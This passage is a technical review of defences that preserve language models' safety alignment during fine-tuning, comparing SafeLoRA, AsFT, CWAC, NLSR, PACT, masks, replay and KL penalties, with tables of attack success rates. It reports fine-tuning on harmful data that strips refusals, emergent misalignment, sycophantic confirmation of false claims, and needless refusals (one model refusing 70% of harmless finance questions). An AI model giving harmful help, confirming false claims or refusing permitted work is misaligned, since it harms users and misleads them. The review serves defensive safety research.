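Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, tested both on mathematics data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. These are the attack success rates (ASRs) on StrongREJECT, one of their three safety benchmarks.

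| Model | Before training | Plain training | SafeLoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 71.3% | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 81.5% | 0.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.0% | 63.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 89.5% | 67.4% | 88.5% |

SafeLoRA had a perfect result on Llama-3.1-8B, but the projection seems to have removed the new learning along with the harm, since the model's mathematics accuracy was 72.9%, below the 73.4% it had before training. On Qwen2.5-7B, SafeLoRA gave no protection when the task was sorting news articles. The ASR was 94.9%, higher than the 83.7% after plain training. A threshold that triggers the projection in nearly every layer of the Llama model and hardly any layer of the Qwen model would produce this pattern.

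AsFT's failures may have a different cause. Its penalty discourages the weights from leaving a line but doesn't distinguish between the two directions along it. Subtracting V from the aligned model's weights would therefore restore the unaligned base model without incurring a penalty. Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments also suggest this explanation, since in their smaller Qwen model the alignment directions retained more of a harmful update than random directions did.

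Han and colleagues apply the SafeLoRA projection only to neurons that score highly on harmful prompts but not on ordinary ones, which hold about 5% of the parameters. On Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on Alpaca, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 55% to 14%, compared with 30% for SafeLoRA. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the narrower projection lowered the ASR only from 58% to 45%. Both datasets were harmless, so the results don't show whether it would still work after fine-tuning on harmful data.

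### Projecting updates into a null space

Null-space projection preserves a layer's outputs on harmful prompts. The provider runs the aligned model on prompts it refuses and collects the inputs to a weight matrix W as the columns of a matrix X. An update ΔW leaves the layer's outputs on those prompts unchanged if ΔW X = 0. To enforce this, the program finds the eigenvectors of XXᵀ with eigenvalues near zero, which are the directions along which the inputs have almost no component. It makes these eigenvectors the columns of a matrix Û and replaces each update with ΔW ÛÛᵀ.

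Suppose a layer has two inputs, and every reference prompt gives them equal values, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). The projection then allows a weight change of (0.1, −0.1), because its effects on the output cancel for these prompts. But for a harmful prompt with inputs (1, 0.5), the same change shifts the output by 0.05. The projection therefore preserves the layer's output on other harmful prompts only to the extent that their inputs resemble those of the reference prompts.

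Projection can give a stronger guarantee than a mask on the reference prompts. If the projection is exact for every trained matrix, the first layer's outputs on those prompts stay the same, so the second layer's inputs do too, and so on through the model. The model's replies to those prompts therefore begin exactly as they did before fine-tuning.

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) combines such a projection with a LoRA starting point built from the weight components that matter least to safety. Removing the projection raised the harmful score from 3.6% to 52%, while task accuracy rose only from 28.0% to 28.6%. Removing the special starting point instead raised the harmful score only to 5.2%. The projection was learned from a few hundred prompts, and the method did better than AsFT on both safety and accuracy.

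### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that a constraint on weights alone cannot preserve safety. If a layer's weights change by ΔW and its input h changes by Δh, its output before the activation function changes by roughly

W Δh + ΔW h

A weight constraint limits only the second term. Holding the activations steady on known prompts limits the first term, but the weights can still change in ways that alter behaviour on new prompts. This argument is sound when the constraint covers only part of the model, and Aguilar found the same weakness in frozen neurons whose inputs changed. It doesn't apply when every weight is frozen, because then the inputs for a given prompt can't change either.

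The coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC) method uses a null-space projection computed once before training. It also uses a sparse autoencoder to pick out internal features tied to refusal, and records their values on a set of harmful prompts. With every training batch, the program runs the current model on some harmful prompts and penalises changes in these features from the recorded values, which stay fixed throughout training.

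Peng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on film reviews mixed with increasing shares of harmful data. The table shows what percentage of replies to unseen harmful prompts a classifier flagged as unsafe.

| Method | 5% harmful | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.7 | 78.9 | 74.9 | 82.0 |
| Lisa | 61.1 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 72.2 |
| SafeInstr | 26.8 | 48.4 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| SPPFT | 40.9 | 45.8 | 57.6 | 64.9 |
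| AsFT | 38.5 | 39.9 | 43.6 | 45.8 |
| CWAC | 10.5 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 30.8 |

SPPFT, which freezes a band of middle layers, is the closest of these methods to a hard mask. It prevented some of the harm at every level of harmful data, but at 10% the model still gave unsafe replies to almost half of the prompts. Lee and colleagues' comparison with other bands suggests that this protection may not depend on which layers are frozen.

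CWAC did much better and kept accuracy on the film reviews at about 94%. In a separate comparison, the projection alone beat most of the other defences and the activation penalty alone beat AsFT and SPPFT, but combining the two was safest. The method is sensitive to the learning rate. Increasing it to 0.0001 raised the harmful score from 35 to 68, not far below the 80 for plain training.

### Restoring neurons after training

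A provider can also let training damage the model and then restore the important parts. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this without further training.

The method first builds a reference model that is safer than the one it is meant to protect. It takes one version of the model with light safety training and another with more, then extends the change in weights from the first to the second. If a weight is 1.0 in the weaker version and 1.2 in the stronger one, going half as far again gives 1.3. The method scores the LoRA weights of this reference model on safety examples and selects the top 20%. After the customer's training, it compares these weights, layer by layer, with those in the reference model. It is most likely to overwrite the safety weights with the reference values in the layers that have moved furthest.

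They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 film-review examples, some of them harmful, and measured the share of unsafe replies.

| Harmful share | No repair | SafeLoRA | NLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 8.1% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 52.1% | 20.4% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 57.4% | 27.6% |
| 20% | 72.9% | 59.0% | 30.5% |
| 30% | 73.8% | 59.3% | 27.3% |

After the repair, accuracy on the customer's review task stayed at about 95%. But restoring the safety weights didn't restore all the refusals. Some of the remaining harm may come from weights outside the selected 20%, which would be rerouting, and some from layers that the procedure didn't change.

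The improvement also reflects more than restoration, because the replacement weights come from a safer model than the original. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the quality of that safer model. NLSR lowered unsafe replies from 53.3% to 46.6% when the starting model had only ordinary supervised safety training, and from 56.6% to 20.4% when it had instead learned from pairs of better and worse answers through direct preference optimisation.

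### Masks in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router activates a few of them for each token. Some designs also have shared experts that run on every token. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) give the shared experts extra safety training so that refusals depend less on which experts the router chooses.

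The SEAL++ version adds a soft mask. Before training, it finds the neurons in the shared experts whose activity differs most between harmful and harmless prompts, typically 1% to 3% of the neurons in those experts, and then penalises changes to the weights attached to them. The mask constrains the defender's own safety training but not the later attack, in which someone with a copy of the weights trains the whole model solely on 300 harmful examples. The table gives the ASR after that attack.

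| Model | No defence | Extra safety training | With the mask as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 86.9% | 74.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeekMoE | 94.1% | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 77.8% | 48.9% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.2% | 47.1% | 33.8% |

The mask helped two models and hurt the other two, and the average was 63% with it and 64% without it. Nearly all of the average benefit therefore came from the extra safety training. Even with that training, three of the four models answered about half or more of the harmful requests after the attack.

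### Freezing in new coordinates

In WSR-Tune, Kim and colleagues reparameterise a layer's weights using the same input statistics as null-space projection. They collect the layer's inputs on harmful prompts with refusals, compute the eigenvectors U of their covariance, and rewrite the weights as WU. Each new coefficient then controls how the layer responds to one pattern of inputs rather than to one input number. They score and freeze these coefficients as they would ordinary parameters, and keep the coordinates and the mask fixed during training.

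The change of coordinates did help on harmless mathematics data. In a Llama-2-7B that Kim and colleagues had safety-tuned themselves, fine-tuning without freezing gave an average ASR of 53.8% across plain and disguised requests. Freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the ordinary parameters lowered it to 34.0%, 21.4% and 18.4%, while freezing 10% of the new coefficients lowered it to 14.7%. The advantage was smaller in Meta's own chat model, where ASR was 6.9% with the new coordinates and 9.2% with an ordinary mask, and mathematics accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

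These experiments don't show how well the method works when the uploaded data are harmful. It leaves 90% of the coefficients trainable, and training that directly rewards answering harmful requests would act on all of them. Its mask also covered 36% of the input activity on mathematics problems, compared with 53% on safety examples, so the new coordinates only partly separate mathematics from safety.

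### Constraining a few words instead of parameters

Wang and colleagues protect the model's probabilities for a small set of tokens. They run an aligned model and its base version on harmful questions and find the tokens to which alignment adds the most probability. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant". During fine-tuning, their method, PACT, penalises the model for dividing probability among the top 50 tokens differently from a frozen aligned copy. PACT computes the list once but uses the aligned copy at every step.

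When a training example already contains the start of a harmful answer, the aligned copy also becomes less likely to refuse, and the penalty then pulls the model towards the copy's less safe predictions. To correct for this, PACT mixes in the predictions the copy makes from the answer so far without the customer's prompt.

Correcting the target reduced the attack success rate (ASR) more than the choice of tokens did. On news data with 10% harmful examples, a penalty over the whole vocabulary left the ASR on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, at 73%. Restricting the penalty to the selected tokens lowered the ASR to 69%, and weighting those tokens by importance lowered it to 51.5%. Correcting the target brought it down to 10.5%.

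In the four models that Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics, PACT kept the StrongREJECT ASR between 1% and 12%, without the complete failures of SafeLoRA and AsFT. PACT also kept the loss on harmful examples higher than plain training did, as a working safeguard must. But Wang and colleagues tested only up to 10% harmful data. LwF, which also compares the model with an aligned copy on the customer's own data, broke down between 10% and 20%, so PACT needs testing at higher shares of harmful data.

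### What a constraint adds to replay

The table shows what each method fixes in advance and what it keeps checking while the model trains.

| Method | Fixed in advance | Updated or checked during training | Harmful share tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLoRA | Alignment matrix | Nothing; applied afterwards | 1–30% |
| AsFT | Alignment direction | Nothing | 5–50% |
| SPPFT | Band of frozen layers | Nothing | 5–50% |
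| NLSR | Safety weights and their replacement values | Nothing; applied afterwards | 1–30% |
| CWAC | Projection and target features | Features, every batch | 5–50% |
| SEAL++ | Mask for the defender's own training | Nothing during the attack | 100% |
| WSR-Tune | Coordinates and mask | Nothing | None |
| PACT | Token list | Aligned copy's predictions, every step | 5–10% |
| A-GEM | Stored safety examples | Protected direction, every step | 10% |
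| DER | Stored safety examples and outputs | Trains on them throughout | 10–30% |

Replay counteracts the harmful examples directly, because training on each stored refusal pushes the refusal logit back up. In Alssum and colleagues' mathematics test, the training data included 500 harmful examples and 250 safety examples. If all the safety examples were refusals and the model could not tell the two groups apart, it would minimise its loss by refusing a third of the time, for an ASR of 67%. The measured ASR with safety examples mixed in was 5.8%. Either the model learned to treat the harmful examples as a special case, or training stopped well before the refusal rate fell to a third.

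Replay doesn't always work this well. When models were fine-tuned on film reviews mixed with 10% harmful data, SafeInstr left 6.4% of replies unsafe in Alssum and colleagues' experiment and 48.4% in Peng and colleagues'. The two teams used different versions of Llama-2, safety data and judges. Alssum and colleagues also took their stored examples from the same dataset that had been used to align the model, which may have made the examples unusually effective.

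There is some evidence that a mask can improve replay. When Kim and colleagues mixed refusals into harmless mathematics data, adding WSR-Tune lowered the average ASR from 13.6% to 9.5% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and from 5.8% to 2.9% in the 13-billion-parameter version. But WSR-Tune without the refusals did better than the combination, at 6.9% and 1.4%.

With harmful data, the most informative comparison is between A-GEM and DER, since both had stored safety examples throughout training. A-GEM, which used the examples to constrain updates, had ASRs of 7% to 17%, while DER, which trained on them, had ASRs of 2% to 6%. CWAC beat SafeInstr at every proportion of harmful data, but it also checks the model on harmful prompts in every batch, so its advantage doesn't come only from the weight constraint. A provider would learn more by running DER on the same harmful upload with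 and without a mask.

A constraint could still be useful if it let the provider replay less, since models trained with DER refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with about 1% after plain training and 1% to 3% with LwF. But the saving in safety data would be small, because DER kept the ASR at 3.5% on mathematics with only 50 stored examples, fewer than most of the constraint methods need to compute their scores or projections.

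## Testing whether alignment or only a benchmark was protected

Most studies of the safeguard use refusals of harmful requests to score parameters, then test the model on more harmful requests, often from the same collection. Wei and colleagues, for example, took both sets from AdvBench, as did Li and Kim. A low attack success rate (ASR) on such a test is good evidence that the model still refuses requests of that kind, but weak evidence that it kept everything else it learned in safety training.

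### What a refusal test leaves out

A refusal test can't detect a loss of honesty, such as the invented answers that Shi and colleagues found after harmless fine-tuning. An English test will miss damage to refusals in Thai or Bengali. Most tests send a single request, whereas a real user may approach a harmful subject over many turns. A model acting as an agent, using tools to carry out a task, can do harm through a series of actions without receiving a request it should refuse.

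ASR also doesn't measure needless refusals, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. General benchmarks can miss them too. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used importance scores to find the weights that help a model write harmful answers, then deleted at most about 0.001% of all weights. Scores on general benchmarks stayed largely intact, but Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing 2% of harmless questions about personal finance to refusing 70%. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered most of these questions, but 73% of its replies now included an apology.

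### How a mask can pass its own test

A mask can make an untested behaviour worse. Suppose a model's output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and fine-tuning has to raise the output for the input (1, 1) by 1. Ordinary training raises each parameter by 0.5, which changes two old behaviours, the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), by 0.5 each.

If the reference data contain only (1, 0), θ₁ scores 1 and θ₂ scores 0, so the mask freezes θ₁. Training must then raise θ₂ by 1 to fit the new example. This changes the output for (0, 1) by 1, twice as much as without the mask, but a test on (1, 0) alone would miss the change because the output for (1, 0) stays the same.

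Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a general lower limit on such side effects. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on some set of evaluation inputs. For fine-tuning on a few examples with a squared-error loss, they show that

spillover ≥ c (γ‖r₀‖ / σ)²

Here r₀ is the error that training has to remove on the new examples, and σ is the maximum change in the outputs on those examples per unit of parameter movement. The overlap γ measures how strongly the evaluation outputs respond to movement in the directions that the new examples' gradients span; specifically, γ² is the smallest average squared response along any of those directions. The constant c is ½ for a linear model.

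In the example without a mask, γ² is 0.5 for each behaviour, σ² is 2 and r₀ is 1. The limit is therefore 0.125, which equals the actual spillover. Freezing θ₁ lowers the limit to 0 for the protected behaviour and raises it to 0.5 for the other.

The theorem implies that keeping the parameters close to their old values is not enough to prevent spillover, which also depends on the direction in which they move. When Awasthi and colleagues penalised the squared distance moved in a small attention network, the parameters moved less, but substantial spillover remained when the overlap was large. They penalised all parameters equally, so this was not a test of EWC. They also found that spillover could grow as the evaluation inputs moved further from the training inputs. A tester therefore can't assume that a behaviour is safe just because it looks unrelated to the new data.

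The result is only a partial guide to language models. It assumes that the parameters stay close to their starting values, and the limit weakens as the number of training examples grows. The experiments used linear models and very small networks.

### Disagreement between benchmarks and judges

Even for harmful requests, a study's conclusion can depend on which requests it uses and who grades the replies. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four chat models from the Llama and Qwen families on harmless data, then tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. After training on grade-school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful replies than the original model on one collection and more on another.

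The results also depended on the grading rule. The classifier Llama Guard judged whether each reply was harmful, and a second model judged whether the reply complied with the request. Compliance rates were generally higher than harm rates, since a reply can engage with a dangerous question without giving dangerous help. For the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

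Incoherent replies caused the most serious errors. Training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, taught some models to answer every prompt with a single letter, including the safety prompts. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe. Qwen3-4B's measured harm rate rose from 27% to 49% after ordinary LoRA training, but was only 6% with SafeLoRA. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that SafeLoRA also reduced the incoherence, so part of its apparent safety benefit probably came from better-formed replies. Counting refusal phrases would also misclassify single-letter replies as unsafe.

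The choice of checkpoint can also mislead. On mathematics, the safest SafeLoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B had a harm rate of 2.5% and an accuracy of 50%, compared with 6.9% and 68% for LoRA. The most accurate SafeLoRA version kept nearly all the learning from fine-tuning and still had a harm rate of only 3.2%. Reporting only the safest version would have exaggerated how much accuracy is lost through protection, while leaving out accuracy would have hidden the loss.

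Automated judges often disagree about individual replies. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 for one pair of safety judges and 0.48 for another. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If two judges each flag 17% of replies and have a kappa of 0.47, they disagree on about 15% of all replies, and each flags only 56% of the replies the other flags. Averages over many replies were more dependable, and overall trends were generally consistent between judges.

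Averaging helps less when the errors all go the same way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with 6,442 human-verified labels from typical adversarial tests, in which someone tries to get past the model's refusals. The judges were on average only slightly better than a coin flip, and they substantially overestimated the attacks' success. The paper also warns that a model can seem robust because its style of reply makes judges miss harmful content. This matters when comparing a mask with replay, because the two may leave the model with different styles of refusal.

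Judges' accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found them more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. A more precise definition of harm may not help much. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the definition or the context conflicted with their prior judgments.

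### Emergent misalignment as a harder test

Emergent misalignment is a harder test of the safeguard than refusal is. The model is fine-tuned on bad behaviour in one subject, such as medical advice, and then tested for bad behaviour in unrelated conversations. A mask that protects only the refusal of harmful requests could fail this test completely.

The result of this test also depends on which questions are used. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

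Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, asked how well a small amount of alignment data can keep bad behaviour within its subject. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to keep it aligned elsewhere, with about 300 examples of helpful and harmless replies. They compared seven methods:

- mixing the alignment examples into the training data, with or without extra weight;
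- a KL penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities on the alignment data close to the original model's;
- a penalty on changes in hidden states on the alignment data;
- gradient projection, with the gradient of the alignment data as the protected direction;
- SafeLoRA;
- direct preference optimisation on pairs of aligned and misaligned replies;
- O-LoRA, which trains separate adapters for the task and the alignment data and pushes them towards different directions.

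The KL penalty adds a second term to the training loss:

L = L_task + β × average of KL(new probabilities ‖ original probabilities)

Raising β protects alignment more but restricts learning. Where a method had a setting like β, Azarbal and colleagues varied it and plotted performance on the medical task against alignment on general questions. The curves showed a consistent trade-off. The KL penalty and preference optimisation gave the best combinations of performance and alignment, and SafeLoRA did worse than the other methods they plotted.

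Simply mixing in the alignment data slightly lowered general alignment. Giving the data more weight raised general alignment but worsened performance on the medical task. Azarbal and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting to the proxy, meaning that the model learned the alignment examples without staying aligned in general. The KL penalty worked much better with the same prompts, perhaps because it keeps the model close to its own earlier probabilities instead of teaching it the style of a few hundred outside replies.

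In a second experiment, they trained the small model Gemma-2b-it on problems about greatest common divisors. Whenever a user in the data proposed an answer, the answer was correct and the assistant confirmed it. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong claims, even about capital cities and medicine. In the alignment data, an assistant corrected wrong claims about capitals. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and alignment, although the results varied widely across six runs. The model stopped confirming wrong divisor answers only when it was trained on corrections of such answers, so narrow alignment data may protect only closely related behaviour.

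A toy experiment showed the same limit. A model learned to assign colours to points according to a trigger word, and then learned to reverse the colours for words about positive emotions. Its accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero. Adding one word from another category usually restored accuracy on that word but not on the rest of its category. With five words, the improvement began to spread, but accuracy on words about negative emotions remained hard to recover.

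### What other defences cost

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defences that a fine-tuning service could use. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine and security. A good defence should prevent misalignment on general questions but still let the model learn from the data, so they also measured whether the model gave bad answers within the trained subject and how well it learned harmless tasks.

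The KL penalty used the customer's own data, so it directly opposed new learning. LDIFS penalises changes in hidden states on the same data. The persona-vector method adds a direction associated with evil behaviour to the hidden states during training, so that training pushes the weights less in that direction. Inoculation prompting trains the model with a prompt that describes it as an evil assistant. The last two methods in the table mix in general instructions equal to 5% of the new data. The selected version uses answers to which misaligned models assign much lower probability than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

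The first two columns of results are averages over the four subjects. The third is accuracy on algebra with redefined operators, and the fourth is accuracy on GSM8K after reinforcement learning with a smaller Qwen model.

| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned within the subject | Redefined algebra | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.0% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 87.7% |
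| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% | not tested |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 34.9% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
| Random general data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 28.5% | 91.3% |
| Selected general data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36.1% | not tested |

The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the redefined operators at all. It did not hurt accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language that models rarely see in training, where the model scored 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. The persona vector left GSM8K accuracy far below the 66% the model scored before training. Selected data gave the best overall results, although about 13% of that model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 4% for the persona vector. Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences between methods are not reliable.

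Selection also generalised in a fair test. For each dataset tested, Kaczér and colleagues chose the extra data using only models trained on other datasets. For the code dataset, for example, they used models misaligned on medicine, law and security.

Neither study tested an importance mask or EWC, so we don't know how those methods would compare with these defences. The closest result on weights is discouraging. Nadaf found directions in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing these directions from the weight updates barely changed the rate of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the removal. Removing them from the hidden states throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model no longer gave bad advice in the trained subject either.

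Nadaf also blocked weight directions taken from models that had already become misaligned. This lowered the misalignment rate from 22.6% to 20.9%, a difference that could be due to chance with about 700 answers per model. All of these results come from one model, and Nadaf chose directions rather than scoring parameters, so a mask based on parameter scores could do better. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's feature penalty worked well at first, but misalignment returned with longer training.

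A mask can also cover the training data instead of the parameters. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, identified the words in bad training answers that fine-tuning had made much more likely, and left those words out of the loss in a fresh run. Emergent misalignment fell 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while leaving out the same number of random words had no effect. The method requires a model that has already been fine-tuned on the bad answers.

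### Early stopping as a cheap comparison

A developer can also stop training before the damage appears. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models and GPT-4o on insecure code. For each open model, they saved checkpoints during a run of about 40 steps, tested each checkpoint with 240 unfinished sentences, and compared the results with those of the same model trained on secure code.

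In five of the seven open-model runs that became misaligned, the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. The average share learned by that point across all seven runs was 93%. For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints were not available, training at 3% of the default learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance. A mask should match these results to justify the extra work of scoring parameters.

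Early stopping failed for models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. All 12 models in that experiment became misaligned, and none could keep 90% of its task performance without misalignment. The training data taught something close to what the test measured, so the models learned both together.

The method also risks protecting only a proxy for alignment, because it uses the same benchmark to choose the checkpoint and to evaluate it. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the alignment test showed no significant damage until after step 36, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, had already fallen by step 3. Across the study, only 5 of 15 affected cases showed both kinds of damage. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, so some of the misalignment was probably present but hidden.

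### When protecting one behaviour might protect others

The strongest argument for the safeguard is that many behaviours may depend on the same parameters. If honesty and the refusal of fraud, malware and hate speech all share a small set of weights, a mask based on one of them would help protect the rest, so narrow reference data would matter much less.

There is evidence that related kinds of bad behaviour share weights. Orgad and colleagues scored weights using harmful answers about one subject, such as malware, and deleted the highest-scoring ones that were not needed for general ability. Answers to harmful requests on other subjects also became much less harmful. To keep the test fair, they excluded requests that belonged to both subjects, such as malware for stealing personal data.

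They then applied the method to emergent misalignment. They scored weights on bad answers in one subject, deleted those weights from the original model, and fine-tuned the model on bad answers in another subject. In most cases this reduced misalignment on general questions, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour. Deleting random weights did not have this effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a related result for three separately trained versions of a small Qwen model. Restoring the original contributions of five attention heads in each version reduced misalignment more than restoring those of random heads.

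These experiments deleted or restored components instead of freezing them. This matters because a deleted weight can't contribute to bad behaviour, whereas a frozen weight remains active and training can change its inputs. Repeating the experiment of Orgad and colleagues with the same weights frozen would be simple, but none of these studies did so.

Different kinds of safe behaviour seem to share far fewer weights. Orgad and colleagues found separate sets of weights for writing harmful content, refusing requests, explaining why a request is harmful and detecting harm. Any two of these sets shared less than 3.3% of their weights. Deleting the weights for harmful answers did not prevent emergent misalignment. However, deleting the refusal weights made the models worse at explaining and detecting harm, so these abilities depend on each other indirectly.

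Even refusal may not have one fixed set of parameters. *SafeEvo* (2026) finds several partly overlapping groups of components in Llama-3-8B that can each support refusals, and reports that these groups gradually change during safety training. When Lee and colleagues froze the layers up to the depth where they had located refusal, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still reduced refusals to near zero in all six models they tested.

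A mask scored on one kind of harmful request will plausibly also help preserve safe responses to other kinds. The evidence gives little reason to expect it to protect honesty or behaviour as an agent, so those need separate tests.

### A test that could separate the two

A developer with an open model of about 8 billion parameters could run the following test. Bad medical advice is better training data than insecure code for the emergent-misalignment part, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code rarely misaligns models of this size.

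1. Divide the harmful requests by subject and format before scoring. For example, score on direct English questions about drugs and malware, then test on fraud and privacy, in other languages and in conversations of several turns. Remove requests that fit both groups. Repeat with the subjects exchanged, since one division may happen to be easy.
2. Choose several behaviours that play no part in scoring. These could include admitting ignorance, correcting a user's false claim, answering the general questions used for emergent misalignment, and completing a task with tools without taking forbidden actions.
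3. Measure needless refusals. The XSTest collection has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Add ordinary questions from fields close to the protected refusals, such as finance or medicine.
4. Check that replies are coherent before grading them. Then use at least two judges of different kinds, report harm and refusal separately, and have people label a random sample from every version of the model without knowing which version wrote each reply.
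5. Train comparison models with no mask, a random mask of the same size, a lower learning rate, early stopping, and replay or a KL penalty with the same reference data. Compare them at equal performance on the new task.
6. Test throughout training on a separate validation set, and keep the final test for the end. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found that safety generally fell in the first two passes through the data and then improved, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein usually saw damage from insecure code appear late. A single test at either point could miss it.

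If the mask beats the random mask only on requests like those used for scoring, it has protected only benchmark performance. An advantage on requests with new subjects and formats would show that it protects refusals more generally. Only an advantage on behaviours left out of scoring would support a claim about alignment.

### How many prompts are enough

A model that fails on none of n independent prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. This bound comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no failures if the true rate is p, equal to 0.05 and solving for p.

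| Prompts without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model with a perfect score on the 100 AdvBench requests that Wei and colleagues set aside could therefore still have a true failure rate of about 3%. With a perfect score on all 520, the rate could still be about 0.6%, or 6,000 harmful answers per million similar requests. If the 520 requests covered 13 subjects equally, each subject would have only 40, and the failure rate on any one subject could be as high as 7%.

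These limits hold only if the judge catches every failure and the prompts are independent. If the judge misses 30% of failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 4.2% even with zero reported failures in 100 prompts. Ten answers to each of 50 prompts provide less information than one answer to each of 500 prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

Comparing two safeguards takes more data. Testing each model on 100 prompts is not enough to distinguish an ASR of 4% from one of 6%, because the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% probability would take about 1,900 prompts per model, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same prompts. A larger sample improves precision only for the kinds of behaviour in the test, so even 10,000 blunt English requests would not measure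 honesty.
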